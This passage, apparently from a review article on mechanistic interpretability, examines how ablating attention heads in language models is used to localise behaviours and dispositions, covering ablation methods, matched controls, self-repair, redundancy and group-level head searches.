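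A further experiment masked a growing number of active heads. Once five or more were masked, previously inactive heads from the fixed top 20 started copying, between 4.5 and 7 of them at the peak. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 to zero by the time 20 were masked, so other heads can take over some of the copying, but not enough to maintain accuracy.

A fixed list of heads still works fairly well in practice. Lin and colleagues used five heads to select passages for a question-answering task, either predicting the best heads at each step or always using the same five. Prediction gave a higher F1 score in four of five models, with the largest gain in Llama-3.1-8B (0.56 against 0.51). The fixed heads did better in Llama-3.2-3B (0.54 against 0.50).

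### Is faithfulness to context a head-level disposition?

A model is faithful to its context if it tends to answer from the text in the prompt, even when its training suggests something else. A faithful answer can still be false, since the text may be wrong. Wu and colleagues come close to locating this tendency in retrieval heads, arguing that the model is faithful when these heads are active and hallucinates when they are not.

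Some of the evidence fits. Masking the heads makes the model invent answers, and the damage is fairly specific. Gema and colleagues found that masking left arithmetic and recall of memorised facts, such as which country Paris is in, close to normal.

However, these experiments mostly show that the heads provide an ability. Wu and colleagues chose needles that the models could not have memorized, so the experiments did not test whether a model follows the text or its memory when the two conflict. A model that can't retrieve a sentence can't follow it, whatever its tendencies. Retrieval heads might be like head D in the invented model from the first section. That model needs head D to correct a statement, but head D doesn't determine whether it does so.

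A better test would use a passage that contradicts the model's memory, such as one that places the Colosseum in Vienna. Suppose intervening on a few heads switched the model's answer from Vienna to Rome, but it could still report what the passage says if asked. That would be good evidence that these heads affect the model's preference for the passage over its memory. Masking retrieval heads can't provide this evidence, because it also removes the model's ability to report the passage.

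In some errors, active heads copied the wrong passage, so activity alone isn't enough for a faithful answer. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) tests sufficiency more directly. It takes a head's output from a prompt that asks for a certain fact and inserts it into a prompt with the same context but a different question, to see whether the fact becomes more probable. A head that passes can push a fact into the answer, but the test doesn't show what normally makes the model prefer the text to its memory. Researchers have therefore localized the ability to use the context to a modest group of heads, but they haven't shown that the disposition to rely on it is localized there too.

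### How in-context learning changed hands

In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, shows that attributing a behaviour to particular heads can be mistaken even when removing them has a clear effect. Earlier work attributed this ability mainly to induction heads, such as the one in the first section that continues A B C A B with C. A rival explanation attributes it to function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". Adding these outputs to a model whose prompt contains no useful examples can make it perform the task.

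Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by its attention on repeated sequences of random tokens. To compute its function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced the head's output with its average on intact prompts, and measured how much the correct answer's probability rose.

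Induction heads and function-vector heads looked like separate groups. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by induction score had no overlap with the top 2% by function-vector score, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated, and the top heads of each kind were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score. Removing induction heads might therefore also remove function-vector heads.

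Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top 1% to 20% of heads by each score and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, which seemed to support the older view. They then repeated the experiment but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage.

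The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because their score measures a causal effect on in-context learning, while the induction score measures only attention. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by selecting heads on 26 tasks and testing them on others. The result also depended on how in-context learning was measured. Some earlier work had defined it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, removing induction heads reduced in-context learning more than removing function-vector heads did in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as the models grew.

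In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but they never saw a function-vector head become an induction head.

Comparison with random heads would not have revealed the mistake, because induction heads passed that test before anyone controlled for the overlap. Most of the evidence for retrieval heads relies on the same comparison. For example, Zhang and colleagues masked two lists of 32 heads, each as a whole, although the lists share eight heads. Masking only the 24 heads unique to each list would show how much of the damage comes from the shared eight.

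## What does removing a head prove?

Most of the causal evidence for retrieval heads comes from ablation. But training fits the later layers to a residual stream that includes every head's output, so ablating a head means choosing a replacement for its output. The result depends on that replacement, the metric and the reference data. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that papers often leave these three choices implicit.

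### Four replacements for a head's output

Let h(x) be a head's output on prompt x, and let M(x, a) be the model's prediction on x when we replace h(x) with a. The common methods of removing a head differ only in the choice of a.

| Ablation | Replacement | What the experiment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a = 0 | what the model does if the head writes nothing |
| Mean | a = average of h(x′) over a set of reference prompts | what it does if the head writes the same typical vector on every prompt |
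| Resample | a = h(x′) for another prompt x′, drawn at random | what it does if the head responds to the wrong prompt |
| Optimal | a = the constant that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) | how well it could do without any information from the head |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the last of these. L measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the original one, and gradient descent finds the constant, starting from the mean. (Some researchers instead flatten a head's attention and leave its output in place, a method that comes up again in the section on refusal.)

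Since heads add their outputs to the stream, zero ablation is equivalent to deleting the head, and mean ablation to replacing it with a constant bias, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, explain. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, make the difference explicit by splitting the output into two parts:

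h(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the head's average output and δ(x) is the part that varies with the prompt. Mean ablation removes only δ(x), while zero ablation also removes μ. If a head writes nearly the same vector everywhere, mean ablation will barely affect the model, but zero ablation may do a lot of damage.

Each method can put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Zero ablation removes a vector that was always in the stream. Mean ablation may insert a vector that the head never writes. Resampling inserts a real output, but it can contradict the rest of the stream, for instance by supplying "Sydney" when everything else concerns Canberra. Optimal ablation looks for the least harmful constant, but Li and Janson acknowledge that it may trigger mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task.

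Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one or unlike any it has seen. Their example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and depends entirely on one component. If the component's information is deleted, the classifier should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss (in KL divergence) of about 0.69. If the component's output is replaced with its output for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of one, and the loss is infinite.

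*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push representations outside their natural range. It calls this harmless in some cases and pernicious in others, for example when the intervention activates a hidden pathway that happens to produce the expected behaviour. Researchers can't easily tell these cases apart because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes, real networks have no ground truth about which interventions succeed for the right reason.

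Heads A and B in the invented model from the first section show how much the methods' results can differ. Each head writes 1.5 units along d on false statements, and the threshold for a correction is 1 unit. Suppose an experimenter replaces both heads' outputs, using reference prompts, half of which contain a false statement.

| Replacement for A and B | Total along d | Corrections on false statements | Corrections on true statements |
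|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 or 0 | 80% | 2% |
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 2% |
| Mean | 1.5 | 78% | 76% |
| Resample, both heads from the same prompt | 3 or 0, at random | 45% | 40% |

Mean ablation has destroyed the model's ability to tell true statements from false ones, but this shows only on the true statements. An experimenter who tested only false statements would conclude from mean ablation that the heads hardly matter, and from zero ablation that they are necessary. Optimal ablation wouldn't help much, because replacing the heads' output with any constant leaves the total on the same side of the threshold for every prompt. The model would then correct either nearly everyone or nearly no one.

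The composition of the reference set therefore matters especially for dispositions. If a researcher tests refusal by averaging a head's output over only harmful prompts, the average will still contain most of the refusal signal.

### How much the choice matters in real models

Li and Janson compared the methods on all 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the name-picking task that Wang and colleagues had studied. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of the loss from resampling and 33% of the loss from mean ablation. None of these replacements contains information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra loss from the other three methods to spoofing. If they are right, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component does not come from losing the information it carried.

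The ranking of components also varied with the ablation method. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking to that of counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with what it produces when the names in the sentence are changed. The correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

Even the two closest methods, optimal ablation and counterfactual ablation, give very different results for some components. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 89% of the loss from counterfactual ablation, but the average loss over all components was only 12% as large (0.0035 against 0.0296). The difference must therefore be concentrated in the components with the largest effects, which are the ones a study would report.

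The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled five heads in Llama-3.1-8B selected for their effect on school mathematics problems. Performance on these problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Disabling five random heads reduced it by about 6%.

Park and colleagues got less reassuring results with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that learned to write out its reasoning by imitating a larger one. They compared "reasoning heads", which were active in this model but not in the base model it was trained from, with "base heads", which were active in the base model but not in this one. Zero-ablating the reasoning heads lowered the score on a set of competition problems from 66.2 to 59.0, while zero-ablating the base heads lowered it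 to 53.0. In a pilot experiment with mean ablation, removing either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50.

Park and colleagues argue that their prompts varied too much in length and content for any average to be representative, so they used zero ablation in the main experiments. They interpret a large drop only as evidence of necessity under complete removal, which is reasonable. But the separation it produced between the groups is not a reason to prefer zero ablation, since the groups may really matter about equally.

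The separation wasn't stable either. On one year's AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems, removing the reasoning heads left the score two problems lower than removing the base heads did. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, removing either group raised the score on the previous year's AIME from 40.0 to 53.3.

### An audit of a routine experiment

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, by Juli Huang of Stanford University, checks each step of an ordinary zero-ablation experiment on GPT-2 small. In the main task, the prompt lists four random words and then repeats the first three, and the model should continue with the fourth.

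The first problem was a coding error, mentioned in the first section, that Huang found in an existing implementation. Researchers usually ablate a head with a hook, a function that changes an activation while the model runs. This implementation's hook zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output, after W_O had mixed the heads, instead of the head's slice of the input to W_O.

Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two hooks had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In a second model, DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no overlap.

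Huang's code therefore tests that the hook changes only the requested slice of W_O's input, and that removing the hook restores the original output. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) also zeroes heads at the correct point, but its check is to remove heads in several orders, all of which must reach the same result once no heads are left. This check is useful, but the faulty hook would pass it, because zeroing every slice of the layer's output also removes the whole layer.

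The second problem was using accuracy to measure the effects of ablation. GPT-2 small got 0% of the simple sums that Huang used as a control task right, so no ablation could appear to harm arithmetic. It got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, and an ablation could lower that score only by making some other word more probable than the right one.

The logarithm of the right answer's probability is a more sensitive measure than accuracy. On the copying task it averaged −0.83 nats (natural-log units), which corresponds to a probability of about 44%, so it could fall considerably without accuracy changing. Measurements of a disposition can miss a decline in the same way. If a model refuses every blatantly harmful request, an ablation could considerably weaken its tendency to refuse before the refusal rate fell.

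Huang then selected the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and measured their effects again on 100 others. The largest of 144 noisy measurements tend to be overestimates, and using new prompts removes this bias. On the new prompts, ablating one of the five reduced the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third.

For comparison, 1,000 random sets of five heads averaged 0.029 nats, and 1,000 sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected five averaged 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412, so each comparison had a p-value of 0.001, the lowest possible with 1,000 draws.

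These are averages over single-head ablations. Huang never removed the five heads together, so the experiment would miss a pair like A and B.

Finally, Huang tested whether the effect is specific to copying by subtracting the effect on arithmetic. This left 0.139 nats for the selected heads and 0.011 for random sets, a difference with a p-value of 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to reporting one larger run, with 500 examples per task, in which the specific effect fell to 0.056 nats, with a p-value of 0.274.

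So these heads matter for copying, but there is no good evidence that they matter more for copying than for other tasks. Three of the five are in the first layer, where a head receives only the tokens and their positions. A first-layer head can't be the later head of an induction pair, because that head uses an earlier head's output, but it could supply something that many tasks need.

But arithmetic isn't an ideal control. GPT-2 small gives the correct sum a probability of about 0.06%, so a further drop doesn't mean it has lost an ability. A task the model can do would be more informative. But the same test did show a specific effect in DistilGPT2, which was no better at arithmetic (p = 0.001).

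### What a matched control has to match

Huang's random sets did more damage when they came from the same layers as the selected heads, which suggests that layer alone accounts for part of an effect. *Thought Anchors* (2025) had to account for this because its "receiver heads", which it scored by how unevenly they attend, are more common in late layers. Its control ablated an equal number of other heads in each layer. When the study ablated 512 heads, about 27% of the total, this was no longer possible in some late layers, because receiver heads were the majority there and too few other heads remained.

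The size of a head's output can matter as much as its layer. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that removing one head in Google's Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with similar activation norms, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads whose output matrices had a similar norm. Most of this head's apparent importance may therefore reflect the size of its output.

The number of random control sets limits how small a comparison's p-value can be. With 20 sets, the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, barely under the usual threshold of 0.05, even if removing the tested heads does more damage than removing any control set. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), which tested heads in models that process images, found that its controls varied widely and repeated two comparisons with 250 sets, lowering the minimum to 0.004.

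### When the ablated model stops making sense

If removing a head makes a model produce gibberish, the model also stops refusing, flattering or correcting anyone. A behavioural measure can therefore show the loss of a disposition when the model has lost the ability to write coherently.

Suppose the invented model corrects 80 out of 100 false statements. After an ablation, it corrects 30, accepts 20 and responds to the other 50 with gibberish. Its correction rate has fallen from 80% to 30%, which gives a necessity score of 1 − 30/80, or 0.63. But if we count only the 50 answers that make sense, the correction rate is 60% and the score is 0.25.

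This error is especially likely with refusal because researchers often detect refusal by keywords. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* looked for phrases such as "As a language model" and counted answers without them as compliance with a harmful request. Gibberish contains no such phrase, so this method would count a broken model as unsafe. The study therefore also counted an answer as harmless if it kept repeating the same string or stopped before 32 tokens. This filter catches obvious failures, but it could still count varied nonsense as compliance, and it would count a short answer that did comply as harmless.

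A measure of harmful content has the opposite bias, because a broken model produces little of it. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, ablating 3% of the heads identified as suppressing refusal brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. The study didn't generate text with more heads removed, because generation might collapse. It removed 10% when measuring refusal with a probe, so no generated text supports that result.

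*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) shows how to check whether an ablation's effect comes from the model producing gibberish. The paper ablated storytelling features found by a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into simpler directions, and rated the resulting text for narrative quality on a five-point scale. In a Gemma model, ablating these features raised the share of degenerate text from 2.1% to 12.7%, while ablating random features raised it to 6.7%.

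The researchers then discarded every prompt on which either the intact or the ablated model produced degenerate text, and did the same for the random ablations. This left 770 of 900 prompts for Gemma, and the main effects changed by at most 0.11 points. The ablation made the model less coherent, but that didn't explain the drop in narrative quality. Ablating heads instead of features did not increase the share of degenerate text.

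The study of reasoning models by Park and colleagues would have benefited from such a check. Zeroing a third group of heads, selected using trivia questions, reduced the small model's scores to zero on all four benchmarks. One of these is multiple choice, where random guessing would earn some points, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

### What a credible claim needs

Neither a positive nor a null result proves itself. Each of the checks below rules out a particular error.

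| Check | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Test that the hook changes only the chosen head's slice, before W_O | ranking arbitrary mixtures of heads |
| Repeat the ablation with another replacement value, and report the reference prompts | mistaking the effect of a strange or misleading replacement for the loss of the head's information |
| Use a graded measure, away from 0% and 100% | missing a real effect |
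| Select heads on some prompts and test them on others | reporting an effect that selection has inflated |
| Compare with many random sets, matched for number, layer and output size | crediting the heads with damage that removing any similar heads would do |
| Measure control tasks that the model can do | mistaking general damage for a specific effect |
| Recompute the result without incoherent answers | counting gibberish as the loss of a disposition |

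A positive result that passes all of these checks supports the limited claim that the heads are necessary on prompts like those tested and that their effect is specific relative to the control tasks. Huang places this one step below knowing what the heads compute, which would take further evidence, for example from activation patching.

Null results need a further check, because the experiment may have been unable to detect an effect. The researcher can ablate a head already known to matter and confirm that the same code and metric detect the change. Even then, the behaviour in the original experiment may have survived only because other components compensated for the ablated head.

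## Why can behaviour survive the loss of an important head?

Redundancy or self-repair can preserve a behaviour after the removal of a head that normally produces it. In redundancy, other heads were already doing the same work and continue to do it. In self-repair, later components change their output after the ablation and make up for part of the loss. Heads A and B in the invented model are redundant. They sit in the same layer, so neither can respond to the loss of the other.

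### Four ways to combine two heads

Suppose two heads, P and a later head Q, together give the right answer a lead of 2 logits over the wrong one. The way the heads combine determines how much of that lead an ablation removes.

| Arrangement | Lost without P | Lost without Q | Lost without both | Regained by restoring P alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: either head suffices | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
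| Backup: Q writes only if P is missing | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Jointly effective: both heads are needed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Additive: each head contributes half | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If either head suffices, ablating one has no effect, while ablating both causes the full loss of 2 logits. If both heads are needed, ablating either one already causes the full loss, so adding the two single effects would wrongly predict a loss of 4 logits. The single effects sum to the joint effect only in the additive case.

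The redundant pair and the backup pair have identical numbers, so no combination of ablations in the table can distinguish them. The experimenter has to record what Q writes before and after removing P. Q's output stays the same under redundancy and grows under self-repair.

Real circuits contain several of these arrangements at once. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls them OR, AND and ADDER gates and looks for them in GPT-2 small's name-picking circuit. The AND gates almost always combined inputs with different functions, while the OR gates typically linked functions in nearby layers.

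### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

That same circuit provided the first clear case of self-repair. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small has to predict "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* found "name mover" heads that copy the name that appears only once to the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked these heads out, other heads that did not normally copy the name began to do so. Wang and colleagues called these heads "backup name movers".

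In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well backup heads compensate for the loss of name movers. "Mary" normally leads "John" by 2.57 logits. Ablating the three name movers reduced the lead by only 0.28, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When they removed the name movers but froze the backups at their normal output, the lead fell by roughly another 0.6 logits, so the change in the backups does help to preserve the answer.

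McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model. They used prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the drop in that logit after ablation. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, since ablation removes the direct contribution and may also break later layers.

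*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* reports that, in the examples it examines closely, a later attention layer contributed more to the top token's logit after an earlier one was ablated. Some late MLP layers had been lowering that logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

Google DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. The model therefore can't have learned to compensate by training with parts missing.

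### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, defined the quantity for a single head:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. The direct effect here is only the part of the logit that comes from the head's write vector without passing through any later component.

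Suppose a head directly contributes 2.0 logits, and removing it lowers the output by 0.5. Self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5 logits, so the rest of the model restored three quarters of the loss. If the output had risen by 0.5 instead, self-repair would be 2.5, an overcorrection. If it had fallen by 3.0, the formula would give −1.0. Rushing and Nanda don't count that as self-repair, because later components also contributed less.

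In "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models", Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For Pythia and the smaller GPT-2 models, they used a million tokens from the Pile, the large collection of ordinary text that Pythia was trained on. For many heads in the later layers, subsequent parts of the model partly compensated for the ablation. This effect, called self-repair, therefore isn't limited to sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary".

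Self-repair was incomplete, so ablating a repaired head still caused a small but noticeable loss. The amount of repair also varied greatly between tokens, and a head could be barely repaired on one and overcorrected on the next. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, that effect had no clear relationship to what happened after ablation. Rushing and Nanda give no overall percentage for self-repair because dividing it by the direct effect often produces extreme values.

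Their formula also misses some ways a behaviour can survive. Head A, for example, has no direct effect under the strict definition, so the formula gives self-repair of about zero when an experimenter ablates it, even though the correction survives. This matters for dispositions because a head that detects a false statement or a harmful request may well act through later components.

### Where the repair comes from

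Some of it comes from arithmetic. Before a model turns the final residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to S′, and everything that remains gets slightly amplified. For a head with no components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

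If the right token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of that and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The self-repair formula then gives 0.29 logits, more than half of the head's contribution, although no other head or MLP has responded to the removal.

This amplification depends on the value that replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zero ablation amplified the rest of the residual stream on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and resampling on 91%. Zero-ablating another head could raise the correct token's logit even when that head had been helping to raise it.

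They estimate that normalization contributes about 30%, but they sometimes describe this as a share of the head's direct effect and sometimes as a share of the self-repair. For the head that contributed 2.0 logits and had 1.5 restored, that would be 0.6 or 0.45 logits. The first reading is probably right, because the calculation they describe divides by the direct effect. They regard the number as a rough indication.

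Another part of self-repair comes from components that normally offset the head's effect. If a head adds 2.0 logits and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.4, the head's net effect is 0.6. Ablating the head removes both contributions, and the missing subtraction counts as 1.4 logits of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons can account for much of it. In Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda do not report what total share of self-repair comes from anti-erasure.

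Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, do give a full breakdown, for the name-picking task in GPT-2 XL. They ablated the ten retrieval heads that contributed most to the right name, and the model restored 0.97 logits:

| Source of the repair | Logits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other heads and MLPs contribute more | 0.51 | 53% |
| Heads that suppress the predicted name suppress it less | 0.32 | 33% |
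| Final normalization | 0.14 | 14% |

The same study removed a direct contribution of 0.5 logits from each of six Pythia models. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12. One reason is that the small model has more suppression to release. Its suppressing heads normally reduce the correct name's lead by 1.1 logits, compared with only 0.2 in the large model. The other heads also compensated much less in the large model.

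If this trend continued beyond 12 billion parameters, self-repair would be a less convincing explanation when ablation fails to remove a behaviour from a large model. But the trend comes from one task and does not measure plain redundancy, which could increase with size. The section on lying and sycophancy covers a failed ablation in a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Does the model react to the damage?

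Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components already push against the head's signal in the intact model and that ablation only releases that push. They therefore consider "repair" the wrong word.

To test this, they varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it. They had four models judge factual statements true or false, and found one or two neurons per model that carried about half of the verdict. They then set these neurons' activation to a strength λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 carries no information about the verdict, and −1 is its value for the opposite statement. A later component's contribution to the right verdict followed

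E(λ) = own + γλ

where own is a constant and γ is the slope. For example, a component with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes −1.0 at normal strength and 0.5 when the signal is gone. An ablation study would record 1.5 logits of repair, but nothing in the model has switched on. A true emergency backup would behave differently, staying flat until the signal fell below some level and only then rising.

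Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response. Gupta and colleagues damaged ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M, without removing them, by storing their weights at low precision. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution but the output fell by only 0.54, which also fits a graded response.

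This is good evidence for a graded response on one true-or-false task, but weaker evidence for the broader claim that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues selected components that write words related to truth or falsity, and on the name-picking task, three of the ten heads they could test did not follow the line.

The dispute is also partly about words, because ablating a head doesn't change the weights, so any response must already be implicit in them. Rushing and Nanda suggest, more speculatively, that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and the next head does the job. In support, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to move names. A backup of this kind would also have a negative γ. However,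 induction heads don't seem to be repaired, so the idea can't apply to every head.

On either account, ablation understates what the head was contributing. The measured amount of repair will also differ between zero, mean and resample ablation, because they leave different amounts of the signal in place.

### Finding heads that matter only as a group

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) show how much a study of single heads can miss in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. They gave vision-language models a picture of, say, a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are. They kept the examples that the model correctly answered "red", then ablated a small group of heads they had identified by patching. Depending on the model, this switched 68% to 96% of the answers to the colour in the picture. The same ablation changed at most 7.5% of answers when the question was about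 the picture itself, so the models could still recognise and name colours.

Two of the five models differed sharply in how far single heads mattered.

| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by ablating the group | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Answers flipped by the strongest single head | 9.4% | 58.7% |
| Share of the group's flips that no single head could produce | 85.5% | 35.3% |

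Testing heads one at a time would have found a strong candidate in PaliGemma and almost nothing in Qwen-VL. Lietzow and colleagues describe this as redundancy and compensation, but it could also happen if the heads' effects simply add up. If five heads each add 1 logit to an answer's lead of 3, removing one leaves the answer unchanged, while removing all five reverses it. In their experiments, ablating a single head reduced the remembered colour's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, which suggests that at least some of the effect is additive.

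Backups are harder to find because, as Gong and colleagues prove, a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head on every measurement of that head in the intact model. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and scores how much the candidate's effect grows. On the name-picking task, this ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. However, the experimenter must already know the main heads, and on a wider set of mechanisms the scores correlated only weakly with measured repair (mean rank correlation 0.12).

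Patching can also miss the main heads. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a head's patching score also includes interactions with other components, so a head whose importance depends on them may go undetected or look too important. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. Patched on their own, the name movers scored 0.14, wrongly ranking below their backups at 0.74, because the backups compensated for them. When the experimenters prevented this by holding later heads at their normal outputs, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

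### A search that scores sets of heads

Since testing every set is impractical, *Slaying the Hydra* introduces JuntaLearner, a method that learns which sets are worth testing. Every head starts with the same chance of being selected. At each step, the method draws several sets of heads and patches in each set's outputs from a contrasting prompt. It measures how far the right answer's lead falls, then adjusts the chances by gradient descent so that heads in damaging sets are drawn more often. It can also hold some later heads at their normal outputs to keep them from compensating.

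The sets start large and shrink as the search goes on. A large set is more likely to include both of two redundant heads, which makes their joint effect visible. Smaller sets help separate these heads from others drawn with them by chance. The final ranking uses the gradients recorded during the search.

The researchers tested the method on five tasks in each of three models, GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives average scores over groups of different sizes, with extra weight on small groups. The highest possible score is 1.

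| Method | Behaviour lost when the group is patched | Behaviour kept when the other heads are patched | Behaviour lost, minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, a rival learned method | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

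With one setting per model, the new method does only slightly better than patching heads one at a time. The tuned version scores higher, but it uses whichever setting scored best for each task and measure, which inflates its scores. On these tasks, then, interactions between heads rarely change the ranking enough to matter much. The clearest practical gain is speed on the largest model, where the slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes instead of 97.

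Blocking compensation corrected the order of the name movers, but it was less useful in the search. Holding all eligible later heads fixed to block compensation lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it made the groups more specific to their task but lowered the other two scores. Starting with large sets of heads helped more consistently.

### The heads that sustain a behaviour and the heads that disable it

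The table's first two measures may favour different heads. If either P or Q alone can sustain the behaviour, disabling it requires removing both. If the behaviour needs both, removing either one disables it. In both cases, searches for the smallest sustaining set and the smallest disabling set would return different answers, both correct.

The choice of objective affected the results. Matryoshka Attribution learns by patching everything outside the group, so it selects heads that sustain the behaviour. Its worst case kept more of the behaviour (0.42) than any other method's worst case, but patching its groups removed less of the behaviour on average than patching JuntaLearner's groups did.

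A disabling set may also contain heads that many tasks need, like head D in the invented model. On Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient-based method matched the best methods at disabling the target behaviour on four of five tasks. But on three tasks, the groups of heads it selected did more damage to the other tasks than to the target. Someone who wants to switch off a disposition needs a disabling set without this problem, and finding a set that can sustain the disposition does not guarantee finding such a disabling set.

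### What null and positive results mean

If ablating one head doesn't change the behaviour, the rest of the model can produce the behaviour without it on the prompts tested. To find out whether the head is irrelevant, redundant, or compensated for by later components, an experimenter can measure its direct effect in the intact model, check whether later components change after the ablation, freeze those that do, and ablate likely partners together. Even if ablating a group of heads has no effect, a backup may lie outside the group. The same problem applies to the joint ablation of sycophancy heads.

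Positive results are more reliable than negative ones, since self-repair usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate rarely changes which ones count as important. Borderline heads are harder to judge, because self-repair may compensate for one much more than for another.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to dispositions. Most of the evidence comes from narrow tasks with one correct next token, mainly the name-picking task. Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text, but they also measured one token at a time. In a refusal or a flattering answer, each token depends on those before it. If the ablated model still begins with "I'm sorry", that opening could lead it to complete the refusal without further repair. Small unrepaired losses could also add up until the model gives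 a different kind of answer. These studies did not measure which happens.

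## Are there truthful heads?

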